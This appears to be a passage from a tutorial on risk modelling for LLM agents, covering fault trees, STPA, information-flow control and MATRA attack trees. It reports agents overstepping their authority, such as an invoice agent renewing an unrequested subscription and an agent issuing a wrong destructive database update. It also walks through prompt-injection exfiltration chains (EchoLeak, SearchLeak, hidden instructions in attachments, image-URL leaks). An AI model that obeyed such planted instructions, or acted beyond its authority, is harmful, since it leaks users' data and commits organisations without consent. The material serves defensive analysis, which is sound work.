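For now, suppose that the model always obeys instructions that reach it, so O has probability 1. Then

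P(L) = 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one leak in 10,000 questions.

The 0.1 for the outbound route comes from an OR gate. Suppose the probability of working is 0.05 for the Teams route, 0.04 for a click, and 0.01 for SharePoint with an accepted invitation. The probability that at least one works is 1 minus the probability that all three fail, which is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 0.097. Adding the three gives 0.1. Analysts often add when the probabilities are small, because the error comes only from the rare cases in which more than one route works.

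The same figures can be used to compare the repairs. The events common to all three sets have a joint probability of 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the Teams version contributes 0.00005, the click version 0.00004 and the SharePoint version 0.00001. Closing the Teams route would halve the risk, and a display that never shows an address composed by the model would eliminate it.

### One email written to pass every check

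The figure of one in 10,000 assumes that an email which fools the classifier is no more likely than any other to get past the link filter and the browser rule. But the EchoLeak email was the work of people who had studied all three checks and adjusted the attack until it passed each one. For that email, the correct calculation uses conditional probabilities:

P(L) = P(R) × P(classifier misses, given R) × P(filter misses, given both) × P(route open, given all three)

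= 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.2

The risk is 2,000 times higher, although no part has changed. On the original test messages, the classifier would still miss 5% and the filter 10%.

Engineers usually read the probabilities in a fault tree as frequencies. If a valve sticks once in a thousand uses, the figure comes from records of many valves, and the valve does not stick more often when someone would profit from it. The classifier's 5% is also a frequency, but it was measured on a set of test messages, and the attacker's email is not a random draw from that set.

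The link filter and the browser rule fit this reading even less well, because both are ordinary programs that treat the same input the same way every time. The Teams route was open in every session until Microsoft closed it, not in one session out of twenty. A probability of 0.05 could therefore only express a reviewer's estimate of the chance that such a route existed, and that chance became 1 once Aim Labs found the route.

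Finding the gaps one at a time also takes far fewer attempts. Suppose each new attempt has the illustrative 5% chance of passing the classifier and 10% chance of passing each of the other two checks. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs on average 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 2,000 attempts to pass all three. One who can test each check separately needs about 20 for the classifier, 10 for the filter and 10 for the route, or 40 in all. Aim Labs used the second approach. Adding a fourth check that misses 10% of attempts would multiply the first attacker's total by ten but add only about ten attempts to the second's.

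Only a few attackers need to be that thorough. If one malicious email in 2,000 is of the prepared kind, it adds as much risk as all the others together. At one in a hundred, the overall probability is

0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0021

or 21 times the original estimate, nearly all of it from the prepared emails. The attacker can also reuse the email. Sent to 1,000 employees who each ask Copilot one question, it would produce an expected 200 leaks instead of 0.1.

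The attacker can partly control even the remaining 0.2. Retrieval systems commonly turn each text into a list of numbers and pick the texts whose numbers are closest to those of the question. An ordinary email is close to few questions, so Aim Labs used a long email that presented itself as a guide to one workplace topic after another, so that many different questions would each be close to some part of it. Schneider cites PoisonedRAG, a study in which five documents planted among millions made attacks succeed more than 90% of the time against simple retrieval, though more elaborate retrieval weakens the effect.

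Schneider recommends giving every check a bypass rate and recalculating the tree with and without it. His sample figures are a classifier that blocks about 85% of injections and another safeguard that blocks about 70%. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, which again holds only if the attacker does not prepare for both. Removing checks in turn is still a good way to compare designs if the analyst also runs the tree with the bypass rate of every bypassable check set to 1. Schneider says one list of permitted domains would cover EchoLeak and two other attacks, but Copilot had such a list, and the data left through a domain on it.

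A fault tree of an attack therefore needs at least two sets of probabilities, one for ordinary malicious messages and one for a prepared attacker. The minimal cut sets are the same in both. From the gap between the two results, a designer can see how much of the apparent safety depends on attackers being unprepared. A later case measures that gap for seven real filters.

Generic probabilities from elsewhere don't solve the problem. The database record for EchoLeak includes a score of about 7% from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. The score dates from November 2026, a year and a half after Microsoft fixed the vulnerability for all customers.

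### Published success rates and repeated attempts

The calculation so far assumed that the model always obeys planted instructions. Some developers test how often their models do so and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These results look like the missing figure for O.

VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that newer ones have replaced. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

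In coding, some attacks on newer models have succeeded. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the June system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, had a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covered, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production. By November, Anthropic had introduced two newer models, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

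It is tempting to take the rate for one attempt, p, and calculate the risk over k attempts. If attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 4.6, with p = 0.178 and k = 200, the formula gives a result that differs from 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁷. The measured rate was 78.6%, which the formula reaches after only eight attempts.

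The most likely reason is that 17.8% is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. For example, an attempt might succeed 35.2% of the time in half of the scenarios and 0.42% of the time in the other half, which averages to 17.8%. After 200 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in every scenario in the easier half and in about 57% of those in the harder half, or 78.6% overall. Many other mixtures would fit both figures, so this is only one possible explanation. Whenever difficulty varies between scenarios, putting the average into the formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts.

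The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success. It assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an attacker who learns from failures improves. A low success rate from a fixed set of attacks would then understate what a patient attacker can achieve.

An analyst also has to know what a published rate measures before using it. If 0.41% is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the formula gives a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. If it is the share of scenarios that the attacker broke within 200 attempts, the chance over 200 attempts is 0.41%. The setting matters as much, since the rate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on the environment. None of these tests involved Copilot, which according to Ravia ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time of EchoLeak. The higher coding figure for the later Opus 4.8 does not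 show that it was weaker than Opus 4.6, because the test may have been harder.

It is also unclear what counts as an attempt when an email sits in a mailbox. The attacker sends it once, but retrieval could select it each time the employee asks a question. If the chance is 0.2 per question, the probability that at least one of ten independent questions retrieves the email is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. If the employee asks for the same sales figures every morning, the questions are not independent, and the probability over ten mornings stays near 0.2.

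The published rates are still useful for checking a designer's assumption that a classifier will miss 5% of attacks. After 200 attempts, the attack success rate was 57.1% with safeguards and 78.6% without. If the safeguards created no new openings, they failed to stop about 73% of the cases in which a persistent attacker would otherwise have succeeded. The designer should therefore expect much less protection from the classifier against someone who keeps trying.

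### SearchLeak, a year later

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes another way to steal data from Copilot, this time from its enterprise search page. The attack started with a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot searched the mailbox and wrote what it found into an image address. In the demonstration, the attack took the title of an email, which can contain a login code.

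Microsoft has fixed this flaw too. It rated SearchLeak critical, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. For EchoLeak, Microsoft's score was the higher of the two.

The upper levels of the EchoLeak tree fit SearchLeak without any change. The basic events below them are mostly different.

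| Branch | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's text reaches the model | Retrieval picks an email that the classifier misses | The user clicks a prepared link |
| Model obeys | Yes | Yes |
| Address stays in the answer | The filter does not recognise how it is written | The browser loads the image before the clean-up runs |
| Something requests the address | Teams, a click, or SharePoint | Bing's image search |

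The third row involves timing. Copilot displays its answer piece by piece as the model writes it, but Microsoft's software made the answer harmless only once it was complete, after the browser had already requested the image. The clean-up worked on finished answers, so a reviewer who tested it on those would have found nothing wrong.

Varonis writes that "each link in the chain is necessary", which means that SearchLeak has one minimal cut set. Removing any member of that set would have stopped the attack, but several repairs that stop EchoLeak would not stop SearchLeak. Keeping outside email away from internal documents has no effect, because SearchLeak's instructions arrive in the user's own query. Extending the filter to recognise every way of writing a link also fails if the filter runs after the image has loaded. Blocking all images and links that the model composes would stop both attacks,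 as long as the software does this before it displays each piece of the answer.

Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia printed in his account of EchoLeak. An analyst who records the basic event as "Teams fetches the address" can cross it off when Microsoft changes the Teams service. Recording it as "a permitted domain fetches addresses for others" requires checking every domain on the list, which Varonis now recommends.

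## A calendar assistant that discloses an appointment: hazard analysis when no part has failed

EchoLeak required an attacker and a gap in a link filter, but an agent can also disclose private information with no attacker and no faulty part. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that resolves clashes whenever its user edits the calendar. It has three tools: `list_events` returns every event with its details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message to an address.

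The user adds "STD treatment appointment" (for a sexually transmitted disease) to their calendar for noon the next day. The assistant finds a work meeting with Bob at the same time and offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The assistant then emails colleagues about the change and includes details of the appointment.

Every tool worked as specified. The model's mistake resembles ordinary politeness, because people who move a meeting usually explain why. Developers could add a second model to screen outgoing email, but Doshi and colleagues object that developers would first have to anticipate the problem, and that the second model might not recognise a sensitive appointment from its title. Fault trees have a similar weakness, because an analyst can draw one only after thinking of the unwanted event. With STPA, analysts look for such hazards by going through the system's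 commands one at a time.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps:

1. Define its purpose: the losses to prevent, the hazards that lead to them, and the constraints that rule those hazards out.
2. Model the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback returns.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in some particular context.
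4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

For the calendar assistant, one loss is that colleagues learn about the user's health. Another is that someone misses a meeting because nobody told them it had moved. The hazards could be:

- H1: a message contains details of an event that its recipient does not attend;
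- H2: an attendee has the wrong time for an event.

Inverting a hazard gives the constraint. For H1, no message may contain details of an event that its recipient does not attend.

In the control structure, the user instructs the assistant, which sends commands to the calendar and the email service and receives the event list and tool results as feedback. Even a simple diagram of this structure shows that feedback from email recipients is missing. Doshi and colleagues suggest that such an agent could negotiate new times by email, but none of its three tools reads replies, so it might never learn that Bob is busy at three.

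### Four ways in which sending an email can be unsafe

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action and say that every unsafe command belongs to one of them. For `send_email`, the four types are as follows.

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The assistant moves the meeting and does not email Bob | H2 |
| Giving the command | It emails Bob details of the medical appointment | H1 |
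| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It announces the new time before changing the calendar, and the change then fails | H2 |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing too long | Does not apply, because one call sends one message | None |

The last type covers only commands that have a duration, such as braking. It would apply if the assistant could switch on automatic replies and left them on after the user returned.

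A command can also be unsafe because of its parameters. An email meant for Bob could omit the new time, disclose the appointment, or go to a different Bob.

The analyst describes the actual context, even if the controller believes something else. "The assistant emails Bob details of an event he does not attend" is an unsafe control action, while "The assistant thinks the title is harmless" is a possible cause, which belongs in the fourth step. In that step the analyst might also note that `list_events` returns every event without indicating who may see it, and that nobody wrote a requirement about the content of emails. In the other kind of scenario, a safe command has no effect, for example because a spam filter intercepts a correct message to Bob.

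Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, so the analyst does not remove a row from the table because of an existing safeguard. The row "emails Bob details of the medical appointment" stays even if a filter should catch the email.

### A shorter route to requirements

Doshi and colleagues adapt this procedure for developers of agents. In their version, developers start with the people affected, ask what each values, and turn each value into a loss. They then look for behaviour that could cause these losses, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements.

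| | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | The user | The other people at the event |
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Behaviour | An email contains private information | The assistant changes an event without promptly telling them |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user authorises it | After changing an event, the assistant promptly notifies every other attendee |

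This version omits the control structure and the four types of unsafe control action. It is much quicker, and the two requirements cover the first two rows of the `send_email` table, but it does not prompt the developer to consider an email sent in the wrong order.

Ordinary software cannot enforce either requirement as written, because words like "essential" and "promptly" need interpretation. Doshi and colleagues therefore turn the first into a rule about data flow. All details of an event are private from people who do not attend it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain information that is private from its recipient. The user can confirm or change what counts as private. Software can apply this rule without recognising medical terms, because it only needs the list of attendees.

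The second requirement becomes a rule that one `send_email` to every attendee must directly follow each `update_event`. Software can check this from a log of calls. As worded, though, the rule also applies to updates that the calendar rejects. The assistant would then have to announce a change that never happened, which is the wrong-order problem again. A better rule would require the emails only after the calendar confirms the change.

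### How labels stop a flow

Information-flow control is a method of attaching labels to data, carrying the labels along as a program uses the data, and blocking uses that the labels forbid. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a system called FIDES. A confidentiality label there can be a set of permitted readers. Text derived from two sources may go only to people who may read both:

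readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

where ∩ means the members that two sets share. If R is the set of recipients, the software allows an email only if

R ⊆ readers(text)

meaning that every recipient is also a permitted reader.

The meeting is labeled with the readers {user, Bob} and the appointment with {user}. Once `list_events` has put both into the model's context, anything the model writes gets the label {user, Bob} ∩ {user} = {user}. Bob is not in that set, so the software blocks the email to him.

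It would also block an email that says only "Can we meet at three instead?" The software cannot reliably determine which parts of the context influenced the model's words, so it treats every part as an influence. The data rule then forbids the email that the order rule requires, so the assistant cannot finish its job.

One solution is to keep private text away from the model that plans the work. FIDES stores such text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A second model with no tools can read the contents and put its answer in another variable. Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also uses it, with a planner that writes its plan as code. The plan in CaMeL cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the planner open a variable and take on its stricter label.

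Software could hide the appointment's title and show the model only that noon is taken, but Bob would still learn that the user is busy then. The guarantee in FIDES covers direct copying of data, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may infer something from which actions the agent takes. They consider a stricter guarantee impractical because the agent could take almost no action visible to outsiders after reading anything private.

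Labels can also record whether a text is trustworthy. Any mixture of trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted, and the software blocks important actions that the model proposes when its context is untrusted. This stops a stranger's email from triggering a payment, however persuasive it is.

A policy designed against prompt injection can miss the calendar disclosure. The policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows an agent to send data if every recipient may read it *or* if the context is trusted. The second condition makes sense against prompt injection, because in a trusted context nobody has tampered with the agent's instructions and the user presumably wants the data sent. But if the calendar counts as trusted, the policy allows the email to Bob whether or not he may read the appointment. The variables in Costa and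 colleagues' tests would not have helped either, since they hid only untrusted text. The calendar assistant needs to check that every recipient of an email may read the data in it, even when the context is trusted.

### Four tiers of enforcement

Doshi and colleagues sort the rules for an agent into four tiers. Software outside the model applies these rules as a gate before each tool call. The gate checks labels and earlier calls as well as the action itself.

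| Tier | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses a flow | Private data may not enter an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a flow | Every attendee gets an email after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits a flow without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Whether to include private information in an email |

Doshi and colleagues suggest several levels of strictness for developers to choose from. The strictest forbids all email after `list_events`. This would prevent the disclosure, but the assistant has to list the events to find a clash, so it could never email anyone about the solution. A looser setting, which requires confirmation only for recipients outside the company, would allow the disclosure because Bob is a colleague. Prewritten message templates fit this case better, as long as the only blanks are for details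 of the meeting itself.

The rules depend on labels that MCP, the common standard for connecting tools, does not reliably supply. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool declare what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output is trustworthy. A label can also be "unsure", in which case the system would ask the user.

They tested the idea on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser checks every sequence of steps up to a fixed length for one that violates a stated requirement. Without the protective rules, it quickly found sequences that put private data into an outside email. With them, it found none, and the assistant could still create an event, move it and email the participants.

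The result shows that, within the model and for sequences up to that length, the rules prevent the leak without preventing all useful work. It assumes that the messages already have correct labels, which is the hard part when a language model writes them. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's calls.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested a working system, FIDES, on AgentDojo. This benchmark has 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, with attacks planted in the data. The agents used GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken.

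| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The task figures come from runs without attacks. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks. Averaged over the four settings, an unprotected agent completes 84% of tasks and FIDES completes 50%. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30%, which is smaller than these results suggest.

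The zeros exclude some attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successful, including three on FIDES that the researchers discounted after inspecting them. Across the protected agents, they discounted attacks that the checks had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that only altered text. An attacker might therefore still be able to make a summary come out empty.

Some of the lost usefulness comes from weak models. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 handled the variables better. Other losses are harder to avoid. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent.

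Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that the usual comparison is unfair. It sets a protected agent that never asks for help against an unprotected one that may do anything, while real products ask the user to approve important actions. They therefore counted the tasks that agents running on o3-mini could complete without any approval:

- 24.3% for a basic agent that has to ask before every important action;
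- 35.5% for the same agent when it asks only if a label check fails;
- 50.1% for FIDES;
- 59.1% for their own system, Prudentia.

Prudentia gives the model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a text once, so a harmless email containing ten things to do needs one endorsement instead of ten approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals over the whole benchmark and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed about 37 and completed 75.7%.

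The comparison assumes that users refuse every malicious action that reaches them, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do. Asking less often may make people more attentive, but one careless endorsement would also cover any malicious instruction in the same email.

Benchmarks may no longer show how much the policies contribute. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares another system with CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Every model tested resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies switched off, so a perfect score on these tasks is not evidence that the policies work.

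The restrictions can also grow as an agent keeps working. If the calendar assistant remembers the appointment, everything it writes afterwards may be sent only to the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this spread for tasks divided among several agents. The simulation used no language model, and an agent that received sensitive data kept the label for the rest of the task. Confining sensitive calls to particular agents reduced the spread, as did using more agents. But adding agents also adds links to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Even the best arrangement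 could not prevent the spread entirely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need safe ways to remove labels.

### A payment that nobody authorised

Labels also work only if someone has identified the right loss. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, in which case each component permits the payment even though nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract.

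Neither kind of label would necessarily catch this payment, because the agent may have found the renewal date in the company's own trusted records and the vendor is entitled to see the payment details. In STPA terms, the payment is unsafe in this context because it creates a new commitment. A rule on the order of calls could prevent it by requiring an employee to approve the specific invoice before the agent pays it.

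OpenAI compares the agent with an employee and with conventional software. The employee would recognise a new commitment and ask, and the software would stop because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent may instead infer that renewing the subscription helps with its task. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for anything beyond it. With those limits, the agent would stop at an unfamiliar action even if no analyst had foreseen it, much as conventional software does.

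This works only if someone can say in advance what the task includes, so Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to narrow agents. A calendar assistant has three tools and one purpose, whereas a general office assistant might have good reason to renew a subscription one day and no reason to the next.

### Wrong labels and missing losses

Even a narrow agent can have wrong labels. The calendar rule takes its labels from the attendee list, so nobody has to judge how sensitive a title is. But if the user writes "clashes with my clinic visit" in the description of the meeting with Bob, the label permits Bob to read it. Third-party tools add to the problem because a careless or dishonest maker can declare private data public. Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring certification of the labels. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that accepts tools with missing or partial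 labels and applies its checks conservatively. More detailed rules for each tool can express more, but *SPA* (2026) warns that the protection then depends on people writing every rule correctly and completely.

A full STPA would probably find more of the missing losses than the shortened method, but it takes a lot of work. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, consider this work the main obstacle to using STPA and have language models draft the analysis. Their software creates an empty slot for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill the slot or explain why that type does not apply, so it cannot simply skip a case such as the assistant failing to send an email.

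The slots do not guarantee a complete analysis, because the model first has to list the losses, hazards and controllers itself. Tetteh and colleagues had the software analyse its own design and compared the results with 29 safety principles they had already written. A program that looked for matching words found 26 of the principles in the results from a pair of strong models and 15 in those from a weaker pair. Both pairs filled in the same kind of table, so a reviewer could easily mistake the weaker analysis for a complete one.

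Doshi and colleagues mention that the assistant could mistakenly reschedule a high-priority meeting, but neither of their two calendar rules prevents this loss. If the assistant moved the user's most important meeting of the year and promptly told everyone the new time, it would comply with both rules.

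## A booking company's support agent: an attack tree with scores

STPA gives a team a list of hazards but no order in which to deal with them. MATRA, published in May 2026, is a method for analysing threats to agents. It ranks the threats by combining attack trees with ratings of likelihood and impact. Its worked example is a fictional one-person company that runs an online booking platform.

The company's only developer uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. The developer gives the agent instructions over the messaging service Telegram, and an email plugin lets it read and answer customers' support messages. It can also run shell commands, browse the web, edit files and keep a long-term memory. It uses shell commands to access the company's live database, which the website, the payment software and the reporting dashboard share. The database password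 is in a file in the agent's workspace.

### From assets to attack routes

In the first of MATRA's four stages, the analyst diagrams how data moves through the system and lists the assets worth protecting. The booking company has seven, including its passwords, its database and its customers, whom an attacker could deceive through the agent's messages.

In the second stage, the people responsible for the business rate how bad it would be if each asset leaked, changed without permission or became unavailable. This step identified nine harmful outcomes, eight of them high-impact. The analyst also decides who or what might cause them. The researchers chose a malicious customer with little technical skill, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and an accident.

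The third stage is the attack tree. It breaks each outcome into objectives that must all succeed, each objective into techniques, and each technique into vectors, which are the specific routes that exist in this system. Schneier advised analysts to pass a tree to colleagues for additions, over several months if necessary. MATRA's analysts also consult catalogues of known threats.

The fourth stage assigns the scores.

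### The theft of customer records

The malicious customer sends a support email with an attachment. It contains instructions that a person would not see, for instance in characters that take up no space on the screen. The agent reads the attachment, looks up other customers' records and sends them out, all while handling one message. In simplified form, the tree is:

```
A customer obtains other customers' records
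└─ AND
   ├─ Model follows the customer's instructions
   └─ Records leave the company
      └─ OR
         ├─ Shell command sends them to a web server
         ├─ Agent emails them
         ├─ Telegram loads an image whose address contains them
         └─ Developer clicks a link whose address contains them
```

Each vector gets two ratings of low, moderate or high. One is how well the vector fits the attacker's skills, and the other is how likely it is to succeed against the existing controls. A lookup table combines them into one likelihood. The analyst then takes the highest likelihood within each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest route, and the lowest of those across the objectives, because all of them must succeed:

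Likelihood = min(highest for manipulation, highest for exfiltration)

Exfiltration means getting the data out. Risk is likelihood times impact, each scored 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high), so it ranges from 1 to 9.

Manipulation rates high because the agent's job includes reading customers' emails. Exfiltration also rates high. The impact is high because a leak of personal data would have legal consequences. The risk is therefore 3 × 3 = 9, which MATRA calls very high.

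The obvious first control is a sandbox, an isolated container where the agent's shell commands run without network access. The next table gives each channel's likelihood of success under three configurations.

| Channel | No sandbox | Sandbox | Sandbox, recipient allow-list and output sanitising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | High | Low | Low |
| Email | High | High | Low |
| Telegram image | High | High | Low |
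| Telegram link | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Risk of the whole attack | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The sandbox closes one channel, but OpenClaw sends its messages from outside the container, so email and Telegram remain open. (A container without a network would normally lose contact with a database server as well. The researchers assume that the database stays reachable, because the agent needs it.)

Schneier described the same effect in an invented example about a safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person more raises the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack then costs only $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the person instead.

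The score falls to 3 once the developer adds an allow-list, which limits whom the agent can email, and software that removes or rewrites data-carrying addresses before a reply reaches Telegram. Manipulation still rates high. The sandbox alone did not change the score, but without it the shell command would be open and the risk would return to 9.

The low rating for email is hard to accept here, because the attacker is a customer and the agent has to be able to answer customers. If the allow-list includes customers, the agent can send the attacker the stolen records in an ordinary reply. The company would need a rule for which recipients may receive which content, such as the permitted-reader labels that could have protected the calendar user's appointment. Otherwise the developer would have to check each reply.

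The researchers point out that the browser runs outside the container, so the sandbox does not stop it from sending data out. Neither of the two added controls restricts which URLs the browser opens. If a planted instruction can make it open a URL that contains customer records, exfiltration is high again and the risk is 9.

The result also depends on the attacker's skill. In the lookup table, a vector that suits the attacker well still has a moderate likelihood after controls have reduced its chance of success to low. With the same three controls, the company could therefore face a risk of 6 from a more skilled attacker.

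### A database update with one condition missing

Another of MATRA's trees has no attacker. The developer tells the agent to cancel bookings still unpaid after 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but omits the "unpaid" condition, so the command cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed transactions, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

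This harm also requires two things. The model has to write a wrong command, which the researchers rate as moderately likely, and the command has to change the data, which they rate as highly likely because the agent has full write access. The harm's likelihood is the lower of the two ratings, moderate (2), and its impact is high (3), so the risk is 2 × 3 = 6.

The remedy is a read-only database role, an account that can look up records but not change them. It makes the second condition unlikely and reduces the risk to 3. The model is just as likely to make the mistake, but the database rejects the command.

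A read-only role would prevent the accident, but it would also reject the correct command, because the developer had asked for a change to the data. The researchers also suggest a less drastic control, in which the agent runs the change provisionally and a person confirms it before it becomes permanent. If the preview showed the number of affected bookings, the developer would have a good chance of noticing that the number was far too large.

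A read-only role does not stop an attacker from stealing data or overloading the database, because both require only read access. In a third tree, a competitor plants an instruction on a web page that makes the agent run a query pairing every booking with every other booking. The query uses so much computing power that the booking platform stops working. Time limits, checks on how much computing power a query needs, and a cap on connections reduce this risk from 9 to 3.

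### What the minimum and maximum do to probabilities

MATRA's ratings are words, but replacing them with probabilities lets us test the rule for combining them. The minimum and the maximum err in opposite directions.

At an AND gate, the rule takes the minimum. This is the highest value the joint probability can have, however the events depend on each other, because two events cannot both happen more often than the rarer one does. If manipulation and exfiltration each have probability 0.5 and are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.25, while the rule gives a cautious overestimate of 0.5.

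At an OR gate, the rule takes the maximum. At least one of several events happens at least as often as the likeliest one, so the maximum is the lowest value the probability can have. With three independent channels that each work with probability 0.3, the probability that at least one works is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.657

The rule gives 0.3, less than half the true value.

Both gates also have a limit on the other side. Together these limits are known as the Fréchet bounds, and they hold for any kind of dependence. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

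max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

The lower limit for "all" comes from adding up how often each event doesn't happen. If one event happens 80% of the time and another 70%, the first is absent in 20% of cases and the second in 30%. At least one is therefore absent in at most 50% of cases, so both happen in at least 50%. The upper limit for "at least one" is the sum of the events' probabilities, and the probability equals that sum when no two events happen together.

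The probability that at least one of the three channels works is between 0.3 and 0.9. It is 0.3 if they all work on the same occasions, for example because one setting controls all three, and 0.9 if each works only when the others don't.

In a whole tree, the two errors can partly cancel, or one can dominate. Suppose manipulation succeeds with probability 0.8 and three channels each have a probability of 0.3.

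| Method | Probability of the theft |
|---|---|
| MATRA's rule | min(0.8, 0.3) = 0.3 |
| All events independent | 0.8 × 0.657 ≈ 0.53 |
| No assumption about dependence | Between 0.1 and 0.8 |

If the events are independent, the rule understates the risk here. With a single channel at 0.3, it would overstate the risk, giving 0.3 instead of 0.24. The rule's score is therefore neither a worst case nor a best case for the whole tree. The range from 0.1 to 0.8 is too wide for most decisions, but it shows how much of the score's apparent precision comes from an assumption about dependence. To narrow it, the developer would have to find out whether the channels tend to be open or closed together.

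*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, warns that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent and that this is rarely justified. Checking the assumption quickly becomes laborious, because five parameters form ten pairs that might be related, and ten form 45.

### A measure of difficulty

The rule makes more sense for a different kind of score. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) defines a score by two operations, one for OR gates and one for AND gates. The cost of the cheapest attack, as in Schneier's safe, uses the minimum at OR gates and the sum at AND gates. The probability of the most likely attack uses the maximum and the product. The least skill an attacker needs uses the minimum and the maximum, because the attacker can choose the easiest route but must manage the hardest step on it.

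MATRA's rule is this last measure with the scale reversed. If a higher likelihood means an easier step, taking the highest likelihood at OR gates and the lowest at AND gates finds the hardest step on the easiest route. This is a sensible way to decide which route to close first, and it doesn't assume that the steps are independent, but it doesn't give the probability that an attack will succeed.

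The probability that at least one attack works can be higher than the probability of the most likely attack. In the paper's example, a thief can get a PIN by stealing a notebook, with probability 0.07, or by intercepting a transaction and breaking weak encryption, with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. If the steps are independent, the probability that at least one attack works is 0.07 + 0.0095 − 0.07 × 0.0095, or about 0.079, compared with 0.07 for stealing the notebook alone.

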